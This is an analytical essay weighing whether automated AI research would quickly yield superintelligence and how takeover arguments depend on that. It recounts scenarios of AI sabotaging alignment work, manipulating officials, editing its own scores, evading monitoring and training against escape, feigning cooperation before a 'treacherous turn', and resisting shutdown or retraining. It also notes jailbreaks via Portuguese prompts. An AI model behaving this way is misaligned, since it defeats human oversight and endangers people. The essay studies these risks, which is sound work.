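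Most of the extra progress comes from the huge workforce that the company has on the first day, rather than from the feedback loop. If every quantity has its median value, software progress starts at eight times its old pace, rises to about ten times, and begins to slow after four or five months, when r falls below 1. By this calculation, the first year brings about four years of overall progress, and the second brings only a little more than one.

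The surveys of AI researchers that Davidson and Houlden used suggested that research speed would jump by a factor of 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of eight because weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements. But they also assume that labour and compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1, so a shortage of experiments never limits how fast research can go. At an elasticity of 0.71, research could reach at most 5.7 times today's speed, so an eightfold jump would be impossible.

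### How much room software has left

Davidson and Houlden estimate how far AI software is from its limits by comparing AI with people. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning. They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 calculations, which would make people about 10,000 times as efficient at learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they use a range from 100 to a million times.

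Human learning could itself be far more efficient. A person who becomes an AI researcher spends much of her life learning other things, and even her best lessons could be better designed. She also can't copy a colleague's knowledge directly into her brain. Davidson and Houlden guess how large each improvement could be and multiply the guesses, which gives a further factor of between ten thousand and a hundred trillion. They cut the top of this range to ten billion in case they had counted some gains twice. In total, software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient.

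*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates gains so large that they have no precedent. The largest gain it reports from Epoch AI's data is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. In an online discussion of the paper, a co-author said he had interviewed people about possible improvements and asked them to guess how big the gains would be. He agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range could also make it more likely that progress stalls early, since software might become very hard to improve long before it reaches its limits.

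Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in their specific numbers. They are more confident in the broad result that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a radically new kind of AI.

### More copies, faster copies and better copies

A company that makes its software more efficient can run more copies of its AI, run them faster, or train a more capable model. Only training a more capable model clearly leads to superintelligence. A million copies of a competent lawyer can handle a million cases, but they may all miss an argument that a brilliant lawyer would have found.

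Davidson and Houlden use Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a millionfold increase in effective compute might provide a thousand times as many AI copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. In their example, 30,000 AIs at the level of a top expert, thinking at 30 times human speed, become 30 million much more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

Greenblatt measures how much better the new AIs would be by rank within a profession. Going from the thousandth-best researcher in the world to the best is a thousandfold improvement in rank, or three factors of ten. He guesses that a millionfold increase in effective compute would improve rank by eight factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden assume that the median technical employee at a leading AI company is about the thousandth best in the world. On this scale, the new AIs would then be ahead of the best human by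 nearly three times as much as that human is ahead of the median employee.

This sounds like superintelligence, at least in AI research, but a millionfold increase is six years of progress, twice as much as in the 60% result. The simulation also starts with AI that is only as good as the average employee, which Davidson and Houlden place about two factors of ten below the best human. If Greenblatt's conversion is proportional, three years of progress is worth four factors of ten, and the AI needs half of that to match the best human. The other half puts it ahead by about two thirds of the gap between the best and median researchers. Ten years of progress would put it ahead by nearly four times that gap.

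An AI with the smaller lead would be an extraordinary researcher, but it would not obviously be far better than the best humans. Davidson and Houlden are more impressed by three years of progress, noting that about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, an early reasoning model. Those improvements were large, but they happened below the level of top human researchers, so they are weak evidence about how far above that level another three years of progress would go.

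Progress could continue after the first year. In the median case, if the supply of chips also kept growing at its recent rate, the first two years would produce roughly six years of progress. The AI would then lead the best human researcher by about twice the gap between the best and median human researchers. That is fast enough for the acceleration premise if the lead is large enough and extends beyond AI research.

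Large numbers of fast AIs might also make up for limits on how intelligent each one is. In a later reply to commentaries on his argument, Chalmers suggested that even if AI were close to the limits of intelligence, "speed and population explosions alone" might produce something very close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that needed only a second to do the work that had occupied hundreds of brilliant people on the Manhattan Project for five years. For practical purposes, that would be superintelligence. But at 120 times human speed, five years of thinking would still take about 15 days. The Manhattan Project also had to build factories and produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would barely shorten that work.

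### Chalmers's argument that intelligence keeps growing

Chalmers calls the step from human-level AI to AI above human level the "extension premise", and the further step to AI far above human level the "amplification premise".

The extension premise is easier to defend. Some methods of producing intelligence can't readily be extended. For example, a more exact copy of a human brain is still a human brain. But if developers reach human-level AI through machine learning, they can probably produce a more intelligent system by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer. The premise only requires that the method can still be improved a little. An AI slightly more intelligent than the best human would satisfy it, but progress could end there.

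Chalmers defends the amplification premise by arguing that an AI more intelligent than its designers should be able to design something more intelligent than they could. If its successor is more intelligent than it is by at least some fixed amount, and the same is true of every later generation, enough generations will reach superintelligence. The argument depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

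Suppose the first AI above human level is 10% more intelligent than the best human, on some reasonable scale. If every generation improves on the last by 10%, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the human. If the improvements are instead 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, each half as large as the last, no generation is more than about 21% above the human. Each AI designs a better one in both cases, so showing that AI can design better AI isn't enough to support the amplification premise.

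A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley suggested a parody of his argument. In the parody, a "superteacher" is someone trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". This wouldn't happen, partly because human brains limit how much anyone can gain from better teaching. Software doesn't have this limit, but it may have others.

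Chalmers thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the limits of possible intelligence. This is a good reason to expect that superintelligence is possible, but a weaker reason to expect that AI would reach it quickly. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers acknowledged that he had no conclusive argument. He thought his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, which none of the commentators had focused on.

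### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but doubts that self-improvement would quickly make it orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and rapid growth often levels off. For example, a 1960 model of world population extrapolated the accelerating growth of the time and predicted an infinite population by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations instead projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

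Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He adds that it confuses intelligence with a talent for design, since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what he did. Thorstad is right, and we can learn almost nothing from the example about the tenth generation of AI designers or later ones.

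Thorstad also gives more general reasons for doubt. Some of them, such as bottlenecks and physical limits, overlap with the objections about compute and hard-to-automate tasks. Another is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easiest ones first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because the research effort behind them grew eighteenfold.

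The best reply is that progress in AI research also adds to the number of AI researchers. Forethought accepts that ideas get harder to find, but argues that the growing AI workforce could more than make up for this. Thorstad's own example of computer chips helps to show why. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in 42 years, while research effort doubled only about four times. That is about five doublings in transistors for each doubling of research effort, or an r of about 5. At that rate, progress would have accelerated if chips had done all the research on chips.

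Thorstad's strongest objection is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the things that produce it. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but it would be odd to call computers 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a review that found the same pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

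How damaging this is depends on the scale used to measure progress. In chess, every 400 points of rating multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Steady gains were enough to take chess programs from losing against world champions to beating them every time. Chalmers noted that an intelligence explosion on one scale may not be an explosion on another. A takeover argument depends more on whether the AI would win than on the shape of its progress curve.

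Davidson and Houlden also assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a similar amount of ability, which is close to Thorstad's point. They disagree with him more about how quickly these increases would come. Thorstad's case is very strong against the model in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom got that result by assuming that improvements become easier as AI becomes more intelligent, and he supported the assumption by supposing that chips had improved with roughly constant effort. The objections are much weaker against a forecast of four years' progress in one year, which doesn't require growth to accelerate for long.

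Thorstad says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Nobody has good enough evidence for the extraordinary claim that AI would become as far above us as we are above mice. The claim that AI could become moderately better than the best human researchers within a year or two of full automation is less extraordinary.

### Whether the gains would carry over to strategy and persuasion

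Davidson and Houlden use a single number for how good an AI is at AI research, so their results don't establish how good it would be at anything else. Chalmers saw the same problem in his own argument. We care about an intelligence explosion because of abilities such as doing science, making weapons and taking over the world. Most of these abilities don't improve themselves, so they will grow rapidly only if they are connected to one that does.

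An AI that is superb at AI research but poor at persuasion could build a persuasive AI instead of becoming persuasive itself. Chalmers thought that skill in design would probably come with the ability to create systems with many other skills, even where the designer lacked those skills.

This makes a purely technical AI more dangerous than it looks, but a designer still needs a way to tell whether the new system is any good. Automatic checks provide one for mathematics, code, and much of computer security, where an attempted break-in either works or fails. Chan and colleagues see how widely learning from such checks generalises as a key question.

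Persuasion is harder to practise, though a company could run huge numbers of conversations and record whether people changed their minds. This would be a poor guide to whether a general could be talked into disobeying orders. Political and military strategy is harder still, because results can take years to appear, opponents adapt, and an AI planning a takeover can't attempt one a thousand times to see what works. It could practise in simulations, but they would be only as accurate as its understanding of how people and institutions behave. New physical technology needs experiments, which take time and materials.

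Skills learned from checkable tasks might still carry over to tasks that are harder to check. Planning a long software project and planning a political campaign both require anticipating problems and keeping track of many details. People who are good at one kind of reasoning are often good at others, but Chalmers points out that this correlation may not hold in artificial systems. An AI far better than us at mathematics may or may not also be a master strategist.

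An AI with uneven abilities could be very dangerous, depending on where it excels. Superhuman skill in computer security could let it steal money, copy itself to other machines and disable things that people depend on, even if it were no better than a good human adviser at predicting how governments would respond. Being superhuman at mathematics gives a system little direct power.

### Where progress could level off

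In about 40% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, the first year brings less than three years of progress. By Greenblatt's conversion, the best AI would then be at most modestly better at AI research than the best person, although the company might have millions of fast copies of it. A takeover argument would have to rely on what those copies could do together, with access to enough computers, money and machinery, rather than on superintelligence.

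AI could also become far better than people at AI research, mathematics and computer security but only a little better at everything else. That would give people a clearer warning than if every ability improved at once, and they could use the same systems to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks. They might not have long to do so, because a very good automated researcher could also work on AI's weaker abilities.

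If progress levelled off, it could resume, since companies would keep buying chips and looking for new methods. Suppose automation brings four years of progress in its first year, and progress then returns to its old pace. If superintelligence is six years of ordinary progress beyond human-level AI, it arrives three years after automation instead of six. If it is thirty years beyond, it arrives after 27 years. The acceleration premise would therefore hold in the first case but not the second, even though the burst of research is the same.

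## Arguments that depend on rapid automated research

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the *AI 2027* scenario and Ajeya Cotra's story about Magma are three well-known accounts of how people could lose control to AI. In all three, automated researchers make years of progress in months. This speed plays a different role in each account, so rejecting the premise of acceleration would weaken some more than others.

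### Aschenbrenner's decade in a year

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a series of essays that human-level AI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". The second essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, starts with an AI that can do everything a researcher at a leading AI company does. That work is all done on a computer, so the AI may still be unable to control a robot or run a biology lab. Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available by then could run enough AI to do the work of perhaps 100 million human researchers, and that the AI researchers would soon think at 10 to 100 times human speed.

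He estimated that better algorithms were increasing effective compute about threefold each year, or about 100,000-fold over ten years. He thinks automated researchers could probably make that ten-year gain in a year or less. He compares it to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. The new jump would start from AI as good as an expert researcher, so he expects it to produce AI vastly smarter than people.

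Aschenbrenner's argument needs only a tenfold speedup from about a million times as much research labour. The main objection is that experiments need compute. His friend James Bradbury asked why tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to the leading models if more research effort would speed up progress so much, and suggested that they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics weren't working on language models, and that those who were didn't know what the companies had already learned. He also expects automated researchers to waste much less compute. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the compute used on most projects by a factor of three to ten.

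This is a reasonable reply to Bradbury, but it doesn't establish a tenfold speedup. The standard formula for combining labour and compute implies that a million times as much labour with today's compute would make research more than 20 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution is 0.83, but less than six times as fast if it is 0.71. Aschenbrenner's estimate falls between these results, and nobody has measured the elasticity well enough to choose between them.

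He also has to answer the objection that ideas get harder to find. He notes that algorithms improved about a hundredfold in four years while the research staff at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold, which implies an r of about 2. But this counts only people, and the companies' compute was also growing quickly. The estimate for OpenAI that included compute was just below 1. He argues more convincingly that a millionfold increase in research effort could produce a huge one-time gain even if the feedback loop then faded, provided that a shortage of compute didn't prevent it.

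In this account, people lose because superintelligence is too powerful to resist. Aschenbrenner thinks it could break into military and election systems, persuade generals and voters, or design a biological weapon and pay someone in bitcoin to make it. Much of this is about what a company, a government or anyone else who controlled superintelligence could do with it. It supports an argument for AI takeover only if nobody controls the AI.

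He describes two ways that rapid research makes that more likely. AI abilities develop unevenly, so by the time a system can do all of a researcher's tasks, it will already be far better than people at some of them, such as coding. People would therefore have to align systems that outclass them in many fields from the beginning. The company might also do only one or two big training runs during the explosion, each combining many discoveries from smaller experiments. The next model could then be far more capable than anything people had tested.

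Aschenbrenner's argument still leads to superintelligence without the acceleration premise. He writes that the jump would be "wild enough" at the current pace. In the trends he uses, algorithms and hardware each contribute about a threefold gain per year, or about tenfold together. At that rate, the hundred-thousandfold gain would take about five years instead of one, if companies could keep adding chips that fast. The superintelligence would be just as powerful, but the case that people would lose control of it would be weaker. Several generations of models would come first, each a smaller step beyond the last, and people could study one before building the next.

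### The milestones in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that describes the arrival of superintelligence almost month by month. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, to develop the next.

The scenario gives a "progress multiplier" for each stage. A multiplier of 3 means OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of ordinary AI progress to algorithms and half to growing compute, which doesn't speed up in the scenario. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall AI progress only a little over five times as fast.

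| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Solves well-specified coding problems very quickly, but is bad at long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly matches the best human research engineers, but has worse judgement than most OpenBrain scientists about what to study | 3 |
| March 2027 | Does any coding task as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply | 4 |
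| June 2027 | Does most of the research, though it would slow by half without people | 10 |
| August 2027 | Matches the best human researchers at every intellectual task in AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Is better at AI research than any human, with 300,000 copies thinking about 50 times as fast as people | 50 |

In November, OpenBrain has AI that is vastly better than the best human at AI research. In December, nine months after the superhuman coder, it has AI that is much better than the best human at every intellectual task.

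If each multiplier holds until the next one in the table, and the last holds until December, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress as human researchers would make in about 17 years. Nearly 15 of those years' worth comes after August, when AI can do all of the research. By the scenario's accounting, that is about seven years of overall AI progress in four months. Davidson and Houlden's estimates imply a 10% to 40% chance of that much progress in four months, so the pace in *AI 2027* is on the fast side but not absurd.

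The obvious objection is that research couldn't go that fast with so few extra chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues do allow for bottlenecks. In March 2027 of their scenario, OpenBrain's AI is equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working 30 times as fast, yet it only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress. The later multipliers still require labour to substitute well for compute. With compute fixed, a fiftyfold speedup is impossible if the elasticity of substitution between the two is below about 0.85.

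Kokotajlo and colleagues in effect reply with a wide range. During 2027, the AI in their scenario goes from being able to do most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. They call this pace roughly their median guess and think it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At the slow end, the process would take about five years, which is soon but stretches "months or a few years".

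So far, the pace has been close to the one in the scenario. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 implies that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If AI sped up only the algorithmic half of progress, that is a multiplier of about 2.4. In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 2 to 3 around the end of 2026. METR's estimate is uncertain, and the true multiplier could be anywhere from about 1.5 to about 4. This is weak evidence about the later rise from 4 to 50. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their forecasts up to 2026 largely on existing trends and consider what follows much less predictable.

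### The vote that decides the ending

In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, almost as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage them. Probes of its internal workings also suggest it is thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and in October a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

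The scenario branches at this decision. In the "race" ending, which Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote first because they found it most plausible, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. By December, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, who come to depend on it. December is "probably the last month" in which humans could plausibly have kept control. Agent-5 could attempt a coup then, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it gains influence gradually instead.

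The physical takeover takes another two and a half years. American and Chinese AI systems persuade their countries' militaries to join an arms race, and AI uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct the human workers building robot factories. In 2030, a successor to both countries' systems kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who introduced Cotra to many of her arguments, discussed this kind of AI-managed industry in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his account too, automated AI research comes before the industrial expansion. The factories don't need superintelligence, since people already follow instructions from managers no smarter than they are. But without it, the factories would probably expand more slowly, and their products would be less likely to defeat an army.

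In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies, which contradict one another because they can no longer coordinate their answers. The company shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. A small group of humans ends up in control of superintelligence.

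Rapid research makes the vote much harder. At 50 times today's pace, a two-month lead amounts to about eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress, so the committee fears that even a short pause would give China control of the future.

If automation never made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress more than twice as fast, the 17 years of progress between the superhuman coder and superintelligence would take more than eight years. At a steady four times the human pace, they would take a little over four.

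In the meantime OpenBrain would have something like Agent-3, which is misaligned but isn't scheming against the company. The earlier Agent-2 might be able to escape and copy itself, but Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open how well it would do after the first few weeks. Even the defence officials in the story fear mainly that a rogue AI would ally with a foreign enemy, and aren't especially worried about what it could do alone. Cortés made alliances of this kind, and destroyed the Aztec capital with mostly native armies. Aschenbrenner uses the same conquest to show how far a small force with better technology can get, but the history suggests such a force also needs a lot of local help.

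*AI 2027* therefore fails the strike-out test as written, because it doesn't explain how AI at the level of Agent-3 could defeat humanity. Ordinary research might eventually produce Agent-5 anyway, with the same hidden loyalty to its predecessor, since slower research doesn't by itself fix misalignment. But in the scenario's slowdown ending, a few months and several dozen more researchers are enough to prevent a takeover. The ending is fiction, so it isn't evidence that this would work, but it makes it harder to assume that the problem would still be unsolved after eight years.

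### Whether Cotra needs superintelligence

Cotra's story is harder to classify. Alex, the model that Magma trains, can do anything a human scientist could do at a desk. Magma deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies, each processing information many times faster than a person. The copies design chips and robots, earn money to buy more hardware, and improve their own software, all of which increases their number or makes them more capable.

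Magma's data centre soon contains what Cotra calls a "virtual civilization" that is more advanced than ours. She compares Magma's staff to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The staff can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward the copies for crude results such as rising profits. Eventually the copies can expect to do better by seizing control than by pleasing people. They could capture the data centre and edit their own scores, take the people who enter the scores hostage, or show everyone fake records. Cotra doesn't date the takeover, but she thinks the technology for a galaxy-scale civilisation would arrive about two to five years after millions of copies were deployed, unless people deliberately slowed things down.

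Cotra's argument depends on AI systems having speed, numbers and technology well ahead of humanity's, but it doesn't require superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. In her scenario, Magma tries to build models that are "(at least collectively) far more capable than humans". A million expert scientists who think very fast and share their discoveries could meet that standard even if none of them was much smarter than the best human scientist, though they wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition. The copies in the story do become more capable, but people lose track of what they are doing because there are so many of them and they work so fast.

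Much of Ajeya Cotra's story about Alex, an AI trained by a company called Magma, would hold even if automated research didn't quickly make Alex smarter. Half a million copies of Alex would still produce far more work than Magma's staff could check. Magma would also be reluctant to shut the copies down, because a competitor might deploy a similar system.

Cotra assumes that the copies could win, which is less clear. In her story, Alex's training produces a model whose copies can collectively defeat humanity even before they do any research for Magma, so her conclusion doesn't strictly depend on automated research. But the best support for the assumption is the explosive progress that follows deployment. Without that progress, the case for takeover would be weaker, though not defeated, because Cotra would have to argue separately that many copies at about human level could overpower everyone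 else.

Cotra expects slower progress than in the story. She thinks developers would more likely improve large models continuously over many years, with earlier versions doing some of the research before anything like Alex exists. She isn't convinced that this would be much safer, but she says the rapid version is significantly scarier because it leaves less time to develop better training methods.

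Gradual progress would also give people models almost as capable as Alex that could help supervise it. She considers this an important possible exception to her argument, though hard to put into practice. *AI 2027* illustrates both points, as Agent-3 helps to expose Agent-4 but can't produce conclusive evidence against it.

One objection is that an AI planning a takeover would probably misjudge its chances at least once, and the failed attempt would warn everyone. Cotra replies that Magma's easiest response would be to penalise the behaviour and continue training. That could teach Alex to wait until it was sure of success, which would remove the warning signs but not the danger. This reply is strong if Magma has a few months and is racing its competitors. If it has years, it could study the failed attempt and change how it trains its models. Cotra argues only that a company taking the most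 basic precautions would probably lose control, not that this slower approach would fail.

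## Arguments that need superintelligence but not this route to it

Some takeover arguments need superintelligence but don't need automated AI research to produce it. Without the acceleration premise, their conclusion still holds but the takeover comes later, unless another of their premises also depends on speed.

### Bostrom's paths and the speed of takeoff

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes several paths to superintelligence. Developers could build an AI, or scientists could scan a human brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. People could also make themselves more intelligent through genetic selection, connect their brains to computers, or organise themselves into better networks and institutions. Bostrom expected machines to become the most intelligent eventually, but he thought that having several paths made it more likely that somebody would reach superintelligence.

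Some of these paths are much slower than building better AI. Bostrom reports an estimate that choosing the most promising of ten embryos would add 11 or 12 IQ points, and the children would need about twenty years to grow up before they could do research.

He calls the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence the "takeoff". A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. In these terms the acceleration premise predicts a moderate takeoff. The speed depends on a ratio:

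**rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom emphasises the "crossover", the point after which most of the effort comes from the system itself. From then on, each improvement also adds to optimisation power. An AI company would reach the crossover by automating its research.

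The ratio is closely related to the returns to research effort, r. If software efficiency, A, stands in for intelligence and optimisation power after the crossover is proportional to A, then recalcitrance is proportional to A^(1/r − 1). As A grows, recalcitrance stays constant if r is 1, falls if r is above 1, and rises if r is below 1. In Bostrom's example where intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. That requires each doubling to take no more research than the last, which would make r infinite, far above the published estimates.

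### Which of Bostrom's conclusions need speed

Bostrom argues that the first project to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If the project's AI is misaligned, the AI itself could be that agency.

Whether a single system becomes dominant depends on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the takeoff. Bostrom found that in past technology races the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. Suppose the leading AI project is six months ahead. If the takeoff lasts three months, the leader has superintelligence before its rival's takeoff begins. If it lasts ten years at a steady pace, the rival is 95% of the way through its own takeoff when the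 leader finishes. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome, so even if the acceleration premise is true, it doesn't guarantee a single dominant system.

Other parts of Bostrom's argument don't depend on speed. He claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that power and self-preservation are useful for most goals. He also describes a "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. It cooperates at first because people would otherwise shut it down. In a slow takeoff the AI would have to pretend for longer, but its good behaviour would still be poor evidence of its goals.

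Bostrom devotes a chapter to what might happen if no project gets far ahead. Machine labour could push human wages below what people need to live on, and a singleton could still form later. So people might still lose control without a fast takeoff, but only if several superintelligences with different goals cooperated against them or one pulled ahead after the takeoff. Either could happen, but a defender would have to argue for it separately.

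### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the best-known recent argument of this type in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky founded MIRI's predecessor in 2000 to build superintelligence but later became convinced that doing so would be fatal.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that machines will eventually far surpass people. Developers train modern AI instead of designing its parts, so they can't specify what it will want, and a capable system will probably end up with goals that don't match ours. Power helps with almost any goal, and people might switch the system off, so it has a reason to get rid of them. Developers must also succeed the first time they build an AI that could defeat humanity, because nobody would survive a failure to try again. They conclude that building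 superintelligence with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and they call for a worldwide halt.

An intelligence explosion used to have a much larger role in this argument. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier summarises MIRI's position in the 2000s as being that an AI would rewrite itself until it exceeded all humans combined, and that the process would warp whatever values its designers had given it. Yudkowsky assumed at the time that programmers would write such an AI by hand. The newer explanation, that training produces strange goals, could apply to an AI that never improves itself.

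*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to the book, lists AI building smarter AI as one of perhaps a dozen things that could make a system suddenly pull away from the rest. It adds that "takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome", so on this account automated research affects only the urgency of the problem, because the possibility of a fast takeoff is a reason to act soon.

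The book's takeover story fits that account. A company called Galvanic leaves its new AI, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable realises that it wants new skills and finds a way around its training against escaping. Max Harms writes in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately made Sable unable to improve itself much. It becomes vastly superintelligent only well after humanity has lost power. Yudkowsky and Soares also do not insist on a single dominant AI, since they say they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day to act.

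As a story, then, the book passes the strike-out test. The acceleration premise can be false and Sable still wins.

### Whether the book needs a sudden jump

Many reviewers were unconvinced. Collier objected that the book depends on AI progressing rapidly and sharply from subhuman to superhuman, yet barely introduces the idea. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on this. She disagreed because she found it hard to believe that, without some radical discontinuity, doom was certain or every attempt to prevent it would fail.

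Harms replied that the danger doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, and that Collier was treating "continuous" as though it meant "slow". *AI 2027* extrapolates fairly steady trends and still gets an explosion. In a comment on Harms's essay, Collier conceded that her original wording about an explosion was inaccurate. She kept the narrower claim that the book's argument depends on a large jump between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it, and gave Sable as an example.

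Another commenter answered that Sable's thoughts aren't new, since AI models were considering how to avoid retraining as early as 2024, and that Sable is the first one capable enough to succeed. Sable relies on three technical advances arriving together, but the commenter thought that recent real models had combined about as many.

The story shows that a takeover argument doesn't need AI to redesign itself repeatedly, which answers the objection about an explosion. It doesn't answer the objection about a jump, because Sable's abilities still increase a great deal in one night, and its thinking changes enough that Galvanic's monitoring tools stop working. Ordinary human research could produce a jump of this kind, so the jump is a separate assumption from the acceleration premise.

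The philosopher Will MacAskill also criticised the book for skipping the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post collecting such criticisms, quotes his review at length. ("Foom" is slang for an extremely fast intelligence explosion.) He thinks AI might go from automating its own research to superintelligence in months or years, which would be very fast, but he sees no good argument that it would happen in one leap. People could use each generation of AI to help align the next. So he accepts something close to the acceleration premise but rejects the book's conclusion.

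### Whether lessons from weaker AI carry over

The disputed premise is that people can't learn enough from AI systems too weak to take over to align the first one that could. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom MacAskill quotes, accuses Yudkowsky of conflating this premise with the claim that developers must get alignment right on the first "critical" try. Christiano accepts that claim but says developers can learn something from experiments and failures before then.

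Harms accepts that earlier work is useful but argues that it may still be insufficient. He compares the situation to having only one chance to deflect an asteroid. We already have spacecraft and know a lot that would help, but everyone would die if the mission failed.

This is a sound defence of the claim that there is only one critical try, which holds at any speed. It does not establish that the try would fail, just as having only one chance to deflect an asteroid does not mean we would miss. MacAskill makes the same objection in comments on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He asks how anyone can be so confident that all work before the critical try will be insufficient, including work done with help from near-human AI.

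The best reason for pessimism is that an AI's situation can change abruptly even if its abilities grow gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a time before AI could kill us and a time after. An AI that would lose a fight with humans has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, but a slightly more capable version that would win does not. Developers can't safely test how that version would behave by giving it a real opportunity to take over, and a very capable AI might recognise a fake one. Steven Adler's review of the book compares this problem to landing on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions beforehand.

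But the change may be less sharp. Collier doubts that there is a fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can take over, because its success also depends on what people and other AI systems do. Biological weapons might need many rounds of slow experiments however clever the designer is. There could be a wide range of capability in which AI outperforms human experts but still couldn't take over alone. Some systems in that range might try anyway. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives the example of an AI that has a 10% chance of success but expects more powerful AI to replace it soon. A failed attempt would be a warning, though the commenter thinks an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a significantly new situation.

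The book's evidence that safety measures don't carry over comes largely from existing models. AI companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around the refusals more easily by asking in Portuguese. This is good evidence that safety training can be much narrower than it looks. But people survived this failure and could fix it after discovering it, which is how learning from weaker systems is supposed to work. Doom is near-certain only if at least one fatal flaw stays hidden until an AI can take over, no matter how carefully people study the earlier ones.

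Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a related point in an exchange quoted in the same forum post as MacAskill's review. He argues that anyone who claims alignment would fail even with arbitrarily gradual progress has to assume gradual progress throughout the argument. It then matters whether people would have seen the fatal problem in a slightly weaker model if they had looked harder.

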